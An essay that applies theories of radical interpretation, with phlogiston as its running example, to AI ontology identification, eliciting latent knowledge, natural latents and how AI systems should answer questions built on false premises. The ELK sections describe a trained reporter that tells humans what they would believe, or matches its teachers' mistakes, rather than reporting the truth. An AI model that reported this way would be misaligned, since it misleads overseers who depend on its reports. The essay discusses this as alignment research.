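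This kind of indeterminacy hardly matters to someone answering a question. If we adjust the translation of every other word to match, the speaker will accept the same replies on either reading. Davidson compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The readings of "phlogiston" are more troublesome because they make different sentences true.

### Truth, understandable error or knowledge

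The *principle of charity* is the rule that an interpreter should prefer readings on which a speaker is mostly right or mostly reasonable. Neil Wilson named it in 1959 and illustrated it with a man who makes five statements about "Caesar". Four, such as that Caesar conquered Gaul, are true of Julius Caesar. The fifth, that Caesar married Boadicea, is true only of the British king Prasutagus. Wilson's rule was to take the name to refer to whoever makes the most statements true, in this case Julius Caesar. Davidson applied charity to whole languages. He thought we can understand someone's mistakes only if we take them to be right about most things, though he allowed that a false belief sometimes explains a remark better than a true one.

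Richard Grandy showed in 1973 that choosing the reading that makes the most of a speaker's statements true can lead us to misinterpret them. Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man Paul can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it, and is not a philosopher. In the garden, where Paul has not been, a philosopher is drinking the party's only martini. Paul is obviously talking about the man he can see, even though his remark would be true if we took it to be about the man in the garden. Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity*, which is to attribute to people the beliefs and desires we would have had in their circumstances. In Paul's place we would also have thought the glass held a martini, so we should attribute that mistake to him.

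Timothy Williamson has proposed that we choose the reading that maximizes knowledge instead of truth. In his example, a man who wrongly thinks he can read people's characters in their faces looks at a stranger and makes a string of claims about her. The claims are all false of her but happen to be true of another woman he has never met or heard of. He is still talking about the woman in front of him, because she is the one he can know about.

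Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes, wants and means. He proposed six constraints:

- **Charity.** Karl believes and wants what we would in his place, including the errors we would have made with his evidence and training.
- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
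- **Truthfulness.** He tries to say what is true in his language, and expects others to do the same.
- **Generativity.** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- **Manifestation.** His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle.** His beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on speech. He preferred to work out the beliefs and desires of Karl, the person being interpreted, from all his behaviour first, and only then the meanings of his words. This helps with phlogiston, because we can tell what a chemist expected from charcoal by watching what he heated with it. Lewis's triangle constraint, that Karl's beliefs should be the same whether expressed in his language or ours, is harder to meet. If no sentence of modern chemistry means what "charcoal is rich in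 phlogiston" meant, we can state the chemist's belief only by borrowing his word or describing what he took it to name.

Lewis also hoped to use decision theory to make rationalization exact. Theorems in decision theory show how to deduce someone's beliefs and desires from their preferences, if those preferences are orderly enough. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that the existing theorems cannot show that radical interpretation is possible.

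He accepted that interpretations might differ when none of them fits all six constraints perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. A proof that they could, he wrote, would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. This makes his position very hard to refute, since he would treat any counterexample as a sign that constraints were missing.

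### Six sentences about phlogiston

Suppose a chemist in 1785 says the six sentences below, which reflect views phlogiston chemists held. We can read "phlogiston" as referring to nothing, to hydrogen, or to whatever passes between substances in oxidation and reduction, which modern chemists identify as electrons.

| Sentence | Nothing | Hydrogen | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A metal loses phlogiston when it turns into a calx. | Not true | Not true | True |
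| Charcoal turns a calx back into metal by giving it phlogiston. | Not true | Not true | True |
| The bubbles that rise when iron dissolves in weak acid are phlogiston. | Not true | True | Not true |
| A jar of phlogiston weighs less than a jar of common air. | Not true | True | Not true |
| A candle in a closed jar goes out because the air has filled with phlogiston. | Not true | Not true | Not true |
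| Dry ash contains no phlogiston. | True | True | Not true |
| **Total true** | **1** | **3** | **2** |

If we count truths as Wilson did, hydrogen makes the most sentences true, but the count depends on which sentences we include. Stahl had no jar of hydrogen, so he would not have said the two sentences about the bubbles and the jar. Without them, electrons make two sentences true and hydrogen only one, so we would have to say that Stahl was talking about particles that physicists discovered more than 150 years after his death.

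The chemist of 1785 looks most foolish on the electron reading, because although he is right about metals, he thinks he has collected a jar of electrons. On the hydrogen reading he is right about the gas, and his mistake about metals is understandable, since the bubbles seem to come from the iron rather than the acid. His mistake about the candle is harder to excuse. The air left in the jar does not burn, so he would have to think that hydrogen stops being flammable once it has combined with air.

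If "phlogiston" refers to nothing, five of his six sentences are untrue, and the one about ash is true only because nothing contains phlogiston. Yet all five errors come from one reasonable guess, that a single substance is involved in burning, restoring metals and producing the bubbles. Someone who follows Grandy could therefore prefer this reading, although it gives the lowest score. Someone who follows Williamson has more reason to choose hydrogen, because the chemist had collected that gas and knew how light it was.

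The choice of reading affects the answer. A pound of charcoal, if it were pure carbon, would contain no hydrogen and about an eighth of a gram of electrons. Neither figure helps someone who wants to know what makes charcoal burn. It is more accurate to say that the chemist believed in a single substance with all these effects, and that no such substance exists.

### Can any theory be made true?

A determined interpreter could raise the number of true sentences to five out of six by taking "phlogiston" to refer to hydrogen when it is a gas and to electrons when they pass from one substance to another. In the 1970s and 1980s, Hilary Putnam argued that this kind of reinterpretation is always possible.

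The simplest version rearranges the referents of every word at once. In Davidson's example, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. In general, let π be any rule that pairs each thing in the world with one thing, using every thing exactly once. If a name used to refer to *a*, let it now refer to π(*a*), and if a predicate used to apply to *x*, let it now apply to π(*x*). Then the predicate now applies to π(*a*) exactly when it used to apply to *a*. Every sentence therefore keeps its truth value, although almost every word may have changed its referent.

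Putnam concluded that if the only constraint on what our words refer to is that our theory should come out true, almost any world will contain referents that make it true. In that case, a theory that passed every test we could set would have to be true.

We might object that "Rome" is causally connected to Rome and not to the countryside south of it. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" like any other. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. An interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make our sentences about the constraint true. A causal constraint would limit interpretations however we interpret the word "cause", just as a fence keeps sheep in a field however we interpret the word "fence".

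Lewis's own constraint was that some things are more eligible to be referents than others because they match real divisions in nature. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, metal things a more natural class than green things, and green things a more natural class than "grue" things, which on one version are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. An interpreter has to balance eligibility against making the speaker's theory true. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that naturalness is supposed to make some sentences false that would otherwise have come out true.

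This gives us a reason to reject the reading that made five of the chemist's sentences true, since gas in jars and moving electrons do not together form a natural kind. But it doesn't help us choose between hydrogen and electrons, which are both about as natural as a kind can be. Giving naturalness too much weight would also make us misread ordinary words. A gardener's word "weed", for example, does not refer to whichever botanical family best matches what grows in the flower bed.

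### Witches and star signs

Charity can also make a false theory true by changing what the theory is about. Suppose seventeenth-century villagers say that two witches live among them. We could make this true by reading "witch" as "woman who sells herbal remedies". But people who believed only that wouldn't bury bottles of urine and pins under the hearth for protection, as some English households did. They were afraid of magic, and an interpreter who leaves that out can't explain what they did. An answerer who used the herbal reading might also get a woman hanged by telling the villagers she is a witch, because they would take this to mean that she practises magic.

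A reading that makes an astrological claim true can still mislead people. English youth football teams have traditionally grouped children by school year, which starts in September, and the oldest in each group are more likely to be picked. Someone born under Libra, in late September or October, therefore has an advantage. If "the influence of Libra" refers to whatever causes this advantage, it exists and astrologers are right that it helps footballers. But someone who asks whether Libra helps footballers and hears "yes" will think that the stars are responsible, and will expect the same advantage in a country where the grouping year starts in January.

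*The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality* (Henderson, 1987) treats charity as a special case of a wider rule that we should attribute beliefs and practices we can explain. Charity applies in the early stages of an investigation, where both rules lead to the same interpretation. The wider rule fits both examples. We can explain why villagers believed in witches, since nearly everyone they trusted did too, so we don't need to interpret their belief as true.

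McGinn objects more generally, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's sense, we could never even wonder whether most of our beliefs about the world are false, and plainly we can. Davidson came to accept that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Even if he was right, those true beliefs would mostly be everyday ones about things like rain and rabbits, and someone can be right about nearly all of those and wrong about everything that involves phlogiston.

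### Machines that interpret people

*A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes an attempt to automate this kind of interpretation. It borrows Davidson's method to translate people's arguments into formal logic, and treats the validity of a translated argument as evidence for the translation. This works better for careful philosophers than for muddled ones, because the program might translate a muddled philosopher's invalid argument into a valid one.

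In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies radical interpretation in the other direction, with people working out an AI system's beliefs and goals. Researchers can inspect nearly everything inside an AI system, so they are almost in the position of Karl's interpreter in Lewis's thought experiment. An AI that interprets people is closer to Davidson's interpreter, who can observe only behaviour.

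*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour would not be enough to infer what the person wants. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An AI knows the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair of p and R for which p(R) = π.

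Far too many pairs fit. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that people offered more for chocolate and other goods if their social security numbers ended in high digits. Most of us would call that a bias. But each of these accounts predicts such a shopper's behaviour perfectly:

- She wants nothing at all, and would behave exactly as she does whatever she wanted.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants at each moment is to do exactly what she does.
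- She wants the opposite at each moment, and always does what she wants least.

We would normally reject such accounts because they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and by this measure all three are among the simplest, because a program that generates her behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce any of them. Any pair (p, R) also has a mirror image in which she wants the opposite of R and plans in reverse, which results in the same behaviour. A sensible account of her values is therefore about as simple as one in which she wants the opposite.

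They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the contrived ones. Critics reply that similar reasoning would show that simplicity can't help physicists find the laws of nature, since we could always "explain" the history of the universe by a law that just lists everything that happens. They add that human values could be very complicated and still be part of the simplest way to generate human behaviour. This is a good reply to the conjecture, but it doesn't address the mirror image. Others object that people don't have a reward function at all, in which case there is no correct pair for the AI to find.

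The mirror image would not matter if we only wanted to predict the shopper, since both accounts predict the same purchases. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong says that Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to people to predict them, whereas he wants to know their preferences to satisfy them. An AI that tried to satisfy the preferences in the mirror image would do the shopper as much harm as it could.

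Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs some "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from behaviour alone. People must already share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. But this agreement has limits, since Americans and Indians in one study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

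Lewis's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind, and its wording matters more when the interpreter knows much more than the speaker. In its crudest form, the principle is to attribute our own beliefs to Karl as far as the other constraints allow. An AI that applied this rule to Stahl, using its own chemistry, might well decide that he was talking about electrons. In Lewis's improved version, the interpreter attributes to Karl the beliefs the interpreter would have formed with Karl's evidence. To apply that version to Stahl, the AI would have to set aside what it knows about electrons and work out what someone could reasonably conclude from a few experiments with tin, pitch and charcoal.

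## Can an AI be trained to translate its own model into human concepts?

An AI that has worked out what someone means by a question still has to find the answer in its own model of the world, and that model might have no parts labeled in the asker's terms. Alignment researchers call the task of finding which parts of the model correspond to which human concepts *ontology identification*.

### Making diamonds after nuclear physics

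Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with the example of an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. In the AI's model, a carbon atom is a basic object with the label 6 and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the AI counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

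Then the AI learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects labeled 6, so the count is zero whatever the AI does. A chemist would say that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and would go on counting. But according to Arbital, nobody had proposed a general rule that would make an AI do the same.

The programmers could forbid any model that isn't built from old-fashioned atoms, but the result is worse. The simplest such model that fits the experiments is a world of old-fashioned atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation.

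*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described this problem before current AI systems existed. In its example, an agent believes that its corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five locations. A program searched for the mapping between the two models that best let each one reproduce the other's predictions. It matched the ends to the ends, so the goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. It treated the new middle location as about equally likely to be the old second or the old third. If the goal had been to stand in the old second location, standing in the new middle one would have counted as about half a success.

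This works because the two corridors are so alike. The method was also too slow for large models, and de Blanc presented it only as a starting point.

### A predictor and a reporter

The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues uses training instead of hand-written rules. A *predictor* is trained to forecast what cameras will show, and a *reporter* uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in human terms. People train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will still translate correctly when the predictor's model contains facts they can't see. But a reporter that gives the answers a human would believe, instead of the true ones, could pass the same training.

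People might struggle to learn the AI's concepts themselves, because training could produce a good model with much less computing than scientists would need to reach the same understanding, even with AI assistants. In the worst case, the best model would have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber".

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways an AI's concepts might differ from human ones. The AI's concepts could be finer, if its model contains only atoms while people think of solid objects and liquids. They could be coarser, if the AI forecasts the distant future from unfamiliar principles of sociology that don't involve individuals' beliefs or preferences. Or they could be neither, if the model mixes facts about the world with rules of thumb about how to reason, or consists of tangled correlations with no clear levels.

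They thought a clean physical mismatch was unlikely, and that translation would probably be fairly easy if one did occur. They worried far more about untidy mismatches. They cited the language models of the time as evidence that such mismatches were possible, because researchers could recognize only part of those models' inner workings.

If they are right, the diamond maker and most of the history of science are poor guides to the hardest cases. A modern chemist can explain in a paragraph what Stahl was doing when he turned ash back into tin, but an untidy mismatch between an AI's model and human concepts might have no short explanation.

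### Why the simplest reporter may be the wrong one

People could try to get the right reporter by penalizing complexity during training. A translator seems simpler than a reporter that imitates people, because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's model, while the imitator has to contain a complete account of how people reason.

But the translator gets longer as the predictor's model differs more from the human one. Suppose the account of human reasoning takes 1,000 pages, and the question is how many people are in a room. If each step down to a finer level of description takes 300 pages of translation, the translator needs 300 pages for a model of solid bodies, 600 for molecules, 900 for atoms and 1,200 for fields. With the field model, imitating people is simpler than translating, so a penalty on complexity favours the wrong reporter.

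Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the physical world doesn't have endless levels. But they argue that nothing limits how long a translation could be, and that a messy model could require a long one even without new physics. Training a separate reporter for each question doesn't solve this, since answering even one question may require translating through every level.

They were more hopeful about penalizing computing time. A translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while an imitator has to reason from the camera pictures as a person would. But if the training questions are easy to reason about, imitation takes little computing time, and a translator may have to consult a vast number of the predictor's variables. They left open whether a well-chosen set of harder questions would make translation faster than imitation.

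### Chairs and bad air

Christiano and colleagues set out to solve the problem only for questions with unambiguous answers. Suppose an AI's model contains only constantly changing fields, and someone asks, "Is this the chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should answer "yes", even though its model has no lasting objects. If someone has swapped the chair for an identical one, "yes" would be plainly wrong. If someone has replaced it one tiny piece at a time, it may be unclear whether it is the same chair, but the AI would still be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

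They think such questions may be enough for safety. If an AI can reliably tell people whether they are safe, people can work out harder questions later. And if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

They also discuss people who think that flu comes from *miasma*, or bad air, and ask an AI that knows about viruses whether miasma was present. They wouldn't count a wrong answer as a failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague. But if ten guests caught flu at a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for such outbreaks, they would like the AI to say yes, and to say no if someone had poisoned the guests.

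This treats "miasma" as a name for whatever causes such outbreaks, as the simple causal theory of reference would. The answer is useful because it distinguishes infection from poisoning. But a host who hears that there was miasma at the party may take this to mean bad air, and so air out the room but keep shaking hands.

### Do concepts depend on values?

A question that is clear today can become unclear in a strange enough situation. Some alignment researchers argue that an AI could not learn from factual questions alone how people would extend their concepts to such situations, because people extend concepts to suit what they care about.

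Suppose the organizers of a paragliding event keep a list of qualified pilots. Everyone on it has both a local licence and long experience, and everyone else has neither. Then a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. The earlier decisions don't settle whether this pilot is qualified, so the organizers must decide whether they care more about following the law or preventing accidents.

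Arbital raises the same issue about carbon-14, which behaves chemically like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The diamond maker's programmers had never heard of neutrons, so their definition doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. A more serious example is whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of someone whose interests matter a great deal. We could know everything about chimpanzees' brains and still disagree about whether they are people in this sense.

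The usual reply is to let the reporter answer "ambiguous". An AI guarding a diamond could then reject every plan with an ambiguous outcome. It could keep the diamond whole and in the vault, and nobody would have to decide whether diamond dust is still a diamond.

But recognizing which cases are ambiguous may require some knowledge of people's values. Suppose a machine could rebuild things, atom by atom, as their mirror images. This wouldn't harm a diamond. A dog would look healthy but would starve, because the molecules in ordinary food would have the wrong handedness for its body to use. An owner who had never heard of this problem would give no training answers that warned against mirroring the dog, just as they would give none that warned against turning it to face the other way.

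A cautious reporter could answer "ambiguous" to questions about mirror images of anything, though this would rule out some harmless plans. The owner could also find the problem by asking another factual question, "Will the dog be able to eat?", but only if they thought to ask it. The argument is convincing for an AI that learns only from a narrow set of factual answers, but much less so for one that has also read what people write about their dogs, as language models have.

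### A reading that makes the teachers right

*For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") raises a different objection, which applies even if the reporter does translate. Its teachers can check its answers, but not how it matches the predictor's variables to human concepts. Training therefore amounts to a search for an interpretation of those variables that makes the teachers' answers true, and there may be many such interpretations.

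Suppose the teachers answer 100 questions about whether a diamond is in the vault, and get one wrong because a thief has left a glass copy. If the reporter's word "diamond" refers to a crystal of carbon, its answers match theirs 99 times. If the word refers to anything that looks like a diamond on camera, its answers match all 100 times, so training favours this reading. More questions would rule out readings that fitted by accident, but not one that fits the teachers' mistakes. Wilson's method of counting true sentences has the same fault.

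The reporter might not even use the same translation for every question. It could predict the teachers' answer to each question and then construct an interpretation that makes that answer true, much as Putnam reinterpreted whole theories.

The post's remedy is to teach the reporter with help from experts in *mechanistic interpretability*, who look inside a network to work out what its parts do. They could also follow each part from when it forms. For example, if the trainers are about to show the network pictures of cats, the experts can watch for a new part that responds to cats. The history of a term then helps to settle what it refers to, as in causal theories of reference.

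This is a clear improvement because it favors a reporter that respects the predictor's structure. But the post concedes that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes. The experts would also lack words for much of what they found, so they would have trouble with the untidy mismatches that worried Christiano and colleagues.

### Would a good model share our concepts anyway?

Translation would be much easier if any good model of the world had to contain certain concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that this is so under certain conditions. A *latent variable* is something we don't observe directly but use to explain what we do observe. Suppose that Alice and Bob both study two things, X₁ and X₂, and that Alice's latent variable is A and Bob's is B. The theorem assumes:

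- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each one's latent variable explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Once we know A, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A). The same holds for B.

Alice can then be sure that A is a function of B, whatever variable Bob has chosen, if and only if A meets one more condition:

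- **Redundancy.** We can work out A from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. In outline, the proof is that if X₁ and X₂ each reveal A, then A is part of what connects them, and B must contain A because B explains the whole connection. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as B, since X₁ trivially explains the connection. A must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone.

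Temperature is a good example. When a gas has settled down in a closed container, we can estimate its temperature very precisely from either of two well-separated regions. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one region from those in the other. The example also helps answer the question in de Blanc's paper of how an agent could keep a room at a set temperature after replacing a physics of moving atoms with quantum physics. If temperature is a natural latent, the new model must still contain it in some form. Physicists likewise kept temperature when they gave up the caloric theory of heat.

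The conditions needn't hold exactly. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Each batch almost always shows which side the coin favours, unless the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Their theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can work out the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

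Natural latents do not always exist. The heights of two sisters are connected through their parents, for example, but we can't work out the parents' heights from one sister's height. The agreement condition is also hard to meet when the answerer knows far more than the asker. Stahl and a modern chemist would make different predictions about how a metal's weight changes in a fire, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation of "phlogiston". Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists, and people would still have to find it.

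### Do AI models agree with each other?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as AI models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. Their evidence was that the more capable image models and text models were, the more similarly they arranged the same items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of this similarity came from the size of the models. Some standard measures give large models a positive score even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded, measured how high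 the scores went by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level.

After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall arrangement largely disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models. If each item has 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, two unrelated models would have only about 1 per cent of those neighbours in common.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison varied two things at once, since it compared neighbours with distances as well as small scales with large ones. The paper introduced a large-scale measure that ignores distance. For each model, it found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, like the shortest network of direct roads that connects every town, and then counted how many links two models shared. More capable models agreed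 more on these links too. As the lengths of the links were required to match more closely, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

So capable models seem to converge on which things are related, but much less on how closely. This is encouraging for translating words such as "dog". It may help less with "species", where people already agree that two populations are related and want to know whether they differ enough to count as separate species.

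The evidence also doesn't show why the models agree. They learned from pictures people took and sentences people wrote, so they may have picked up our concepts. Several models trained on the books available in 1780 would probably all have placed "phlogiston" close to "charcoal", even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have begun to build models much like these, though none of the following is limited to texts as old as the phlogiston theory. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the largest, Talkie, only on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters each, and their training texts end at various dates from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares Talkie with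 several other models, including GPT-1900 and one whose texts end in 1875.

It would be easier to ask a modern model to pretend that it is 1930. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that bears only indirectly on the question.

These models could stand in for people who ask questions using outdated concepts, and a modern model could answer them. Talkie suits this well because its makers also released a modern twin, which has the same design and used the same amount of training computation, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. In 1930, physicists generally thought that a carbon nucleus contained twelve protons and six electrons, but physicists now say that it contains six protons and six neutrons. Researchers could train a reporter to translate the twin's model into the physics of 1930, using only questions that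 physicists answered correctly at the time, such as what the nucleus weighs and what its charge is. If they then asked how many electrons the nucleus contains, a reporter that had learned to imitate the physicists of 1930 would say six.

The tests so far do not show how the concepts of 1930 correspond to ours. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that Talkie needs about 41 per cent more information to predict text from after its cut-off than text from before it. A version of Llama trained on text up to 2023 shows almost the same increase across its own cut-off, so the figure probably reflects unfamiliar text in general. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. In one of its comparisons, Talkie did best in every category, while some modern models did worse than guessing because they rated modern wording as more likely than the authentic answer.

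Even a successful translation would have had two advantages that a superhuman AI's reporter might lack. Talkie and its twin were both trained on human writing, so the mismatch between them is probably tidy. The twin's training data may well also include histories of physics that explain what people believed about the nucleus before James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932.

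## What should a superhuman answerer say when a question's terms do not fit its model?

Suppose training succeeds, and an AI can translate its model faithfully into human concepts wherever a translation exists. It still has to decide what to say when someone asks about a thing that has no counterpart in the model, or has several. It could reply in at least six ways. If it knew modern chemistry and someone in 1780 asked how much phlogiston is in a pound of charcoal, it could:

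- **Decline.** "That question has no answer."
- **Correct the assumption and answer the nearest good question.** "There is no phlogiston. Charcoal burns by combining with part of the air, and a pound of it takes up about two and two-thirds pounds."
- **Answer in the asker's terms.** "Nearly a pound."
- **Answer under each reading.** "None if you mean hydrogen, and about an eighth of a gram if you mean electrons."
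- **Ask about the purpose.** "What do you need to know this for?"
- **Teach the better concept first.** "Before we get to charcoal, let me explain what a chemical element is."

A good reply is true, does not lead the asker to infer something false, helps with whatever they are about to do, and is clear enough for them to follow. There is no established rule for trading off these aims, so the ranking and model answers below are an argument from the cases rather than a finding.

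Literal truth is a weak test of an answer. "Truthful AI" (Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system could feasibly have recognized as likely to be false. Answering "none" when someone asks how much phlogiston a material contains meets that standard, but the asker will go on believing in phlogiston. The paper suggests that users could ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day's research would change their minds. But in 1780, a day in a library would have made the asker more confident that phlogiston exists.

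The answerer should probably first rule out any reply that is false or would lead the asker to a false conclusion that matters to them. It can then choose the most useful remaining reply and simplify it until the asker can follow.

### Answers to the five questions

For the asker of 1780, the best answer about phlogiston corrects the assumption:

"Charcoal contains no phlogiston, because no such substance exists. Charcoal burns by combining with part of the air, the gas Priestley got by heating mercury calx, to form fixed air. A pound of pure charcoal takes up about two and two-thirds pounds of that gas, which you can check by weighing the fixed air. Charcoal is still a good fuel and will still turn a calx back into metal."

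The answer describes oxygen by where Priestley got it because his name for it, "dephlogisticated air", would reintroduce phlogiston. Answering "nearly a pound" would encourage the asker to try to extract phlogiston. The figures for hydrogen and electrons are true but don't explain why charcoal burns. Almost anyone who wants a weight for phlogiston needs the correction, so there is little point in asking why they want the weight. A lesson on elements can follow if they are interested.

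The question about caloric needs a different order. For the copper bar between boiling water and melting ice, a good answer is:

"Enough heat flows to melt about 43 grams of ice an hour. Heat isn't a fluid, but for a metal bar you can calculate as if it were. That doesn't work for a steam engine, where some of the heat turns into work and never reaches the condenser."

Here the answer gives the number before the correction because heat in a bar does nearly everything the asker expects caloric to do. Starting with "There is no caloric" might suggest that nothing flows and that the hot end is safe to touch.

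If someone asks for the mass of a particle with a rest mass of one unit, moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, the answerer can give the usual reading and mention the others:

"The particle's mass is one unit, as physicists now define mass. But if you are using Newton's second law, the right value is 1.25 for working out how hard it is to bend the particle's path, and about 1.95 for how hard it is to speed the particle up along its path."

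Answering only "one" would be true, but someone who reasons as Newton did would then choose a magnet that is too weak. Refusing to answer because "mass" has no single referent would withhold three useful numbers.

When nobody knows why the asker wants a count of giraffe species, this seems best:

"The IUCN's specialists recognize four species. Other classifications have ranged from one to eight, partly because biologists disagree about how separate two populations must be to count as two species. If you are filling in a permit, you'll need the list that the law refers to, which may give a different number."

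An answerer could say instead that nature doesn't determine a single number. That is accurate, but many people would take it to mean that biologists can't tell one kind of giraffe from another.

The question about whether a friend believes the shop is open usually deserves an answer in the asker's own terms:

"Yes, she thinks it's open until six, and she's walking there now. It closed at five, so you may want to phone her."

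Answering "yes" to "Does she think it's open?" is useful even if neuroscientists eventually find no place for beliefs in their theories, because she will still arrive at a locked door. A description of her brain wouldn't help the asker, who couldn't follow it. But if what she would say doesn't match what she is doing, "yes" is no longer a good answer, and the answerer should report both: "If you asked her, she'd say it's shut on Mondays, but she's driving there out of habit."

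### When to ask and when to guess

In the answer about mass, the answerer covers several readings without asking which one the person meant. Suppose that nine in ten people who ask for a particle's mass want the rest mass, that a wrong figure wastes ten minutes of the person's time, and that answering a clarifying question takes half a minute. Guessing silently then loses one minute on average, asking takes half a minute, and adding a sentence about the other readings takes a few seconds. But if the model distinguished forty things that "mass" might refer to, few people would read the list, and asking would be better.

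OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a similar trade-off. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user asks for the Giants' roster and the context doesn't show which team they follow, the model should ask or cover all the teams. "Mass" is more like "Rochester" because one reading is much more common than the others. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a model should now cover every reading of an ambiguous question if it can, and seek clarification as needed.

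Neither version of the advice helps much if the asker can't understand the options. A Newtonian couldn't answer "Do you mean rest mass or relativistic mass?" because he wouldn't know there are two, but he could easily answer "Are you trying to identify the particle or to steer it?" So it is usually better to ask what the person is going to do than what their word means.

### Developers' rules on false premises

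OpenAI's 2025 document also gives an example of a question with a false premise, in which a user asks, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" The recommended reply briefly mentions the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere and asks why the user wants to know. OpenAI marks a sterner reply, which apologizes and refuses to agree, as a violation. If the user insists, the model should stand its ground without arguing further. The document also says that deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding is a lie of omission, so a model that knew there was no phlogiston could not just say "none".

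The AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that leads to the same conclusion about "none". It rules out creating false impressions, even through "technically true statements" or "misleading implicature". But Claude may answer within a framework if the context makes clear that it is doing so. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can simply explain the card, because the person can still ask whether tarot can predict anything.

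Answering within a question's framework works for tarot because most people know that others doubt tarot. It also works for a modern historian who asks how Stahl explained burning, since the historian is clearly asking about Stahl's theory. But a chemist in 1780 who asks what is in charcoal has not specified a framework, and would not think to ask whether phlogiston exists.

Some questions can be read in more than one way. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a language model that was asked what happens if you break a mirror, and answered that you get seven years of bad luck. That answer would be good for someone studying folklore but bad for someone who had just broken a mirror.

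OpenAI's flat-Earth reply also relies on scientific consensus. In 1780, a reply based on consensus would have defended phlogiston. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when this puts it in tension with official scientific bodies. A superhuman answerer would need that freedom, but its users would then have to decide whether to trust it over their own experts. It should therefore tell them when it contradicts those experts and suggest a test they can run, such as weighing the fixed air.

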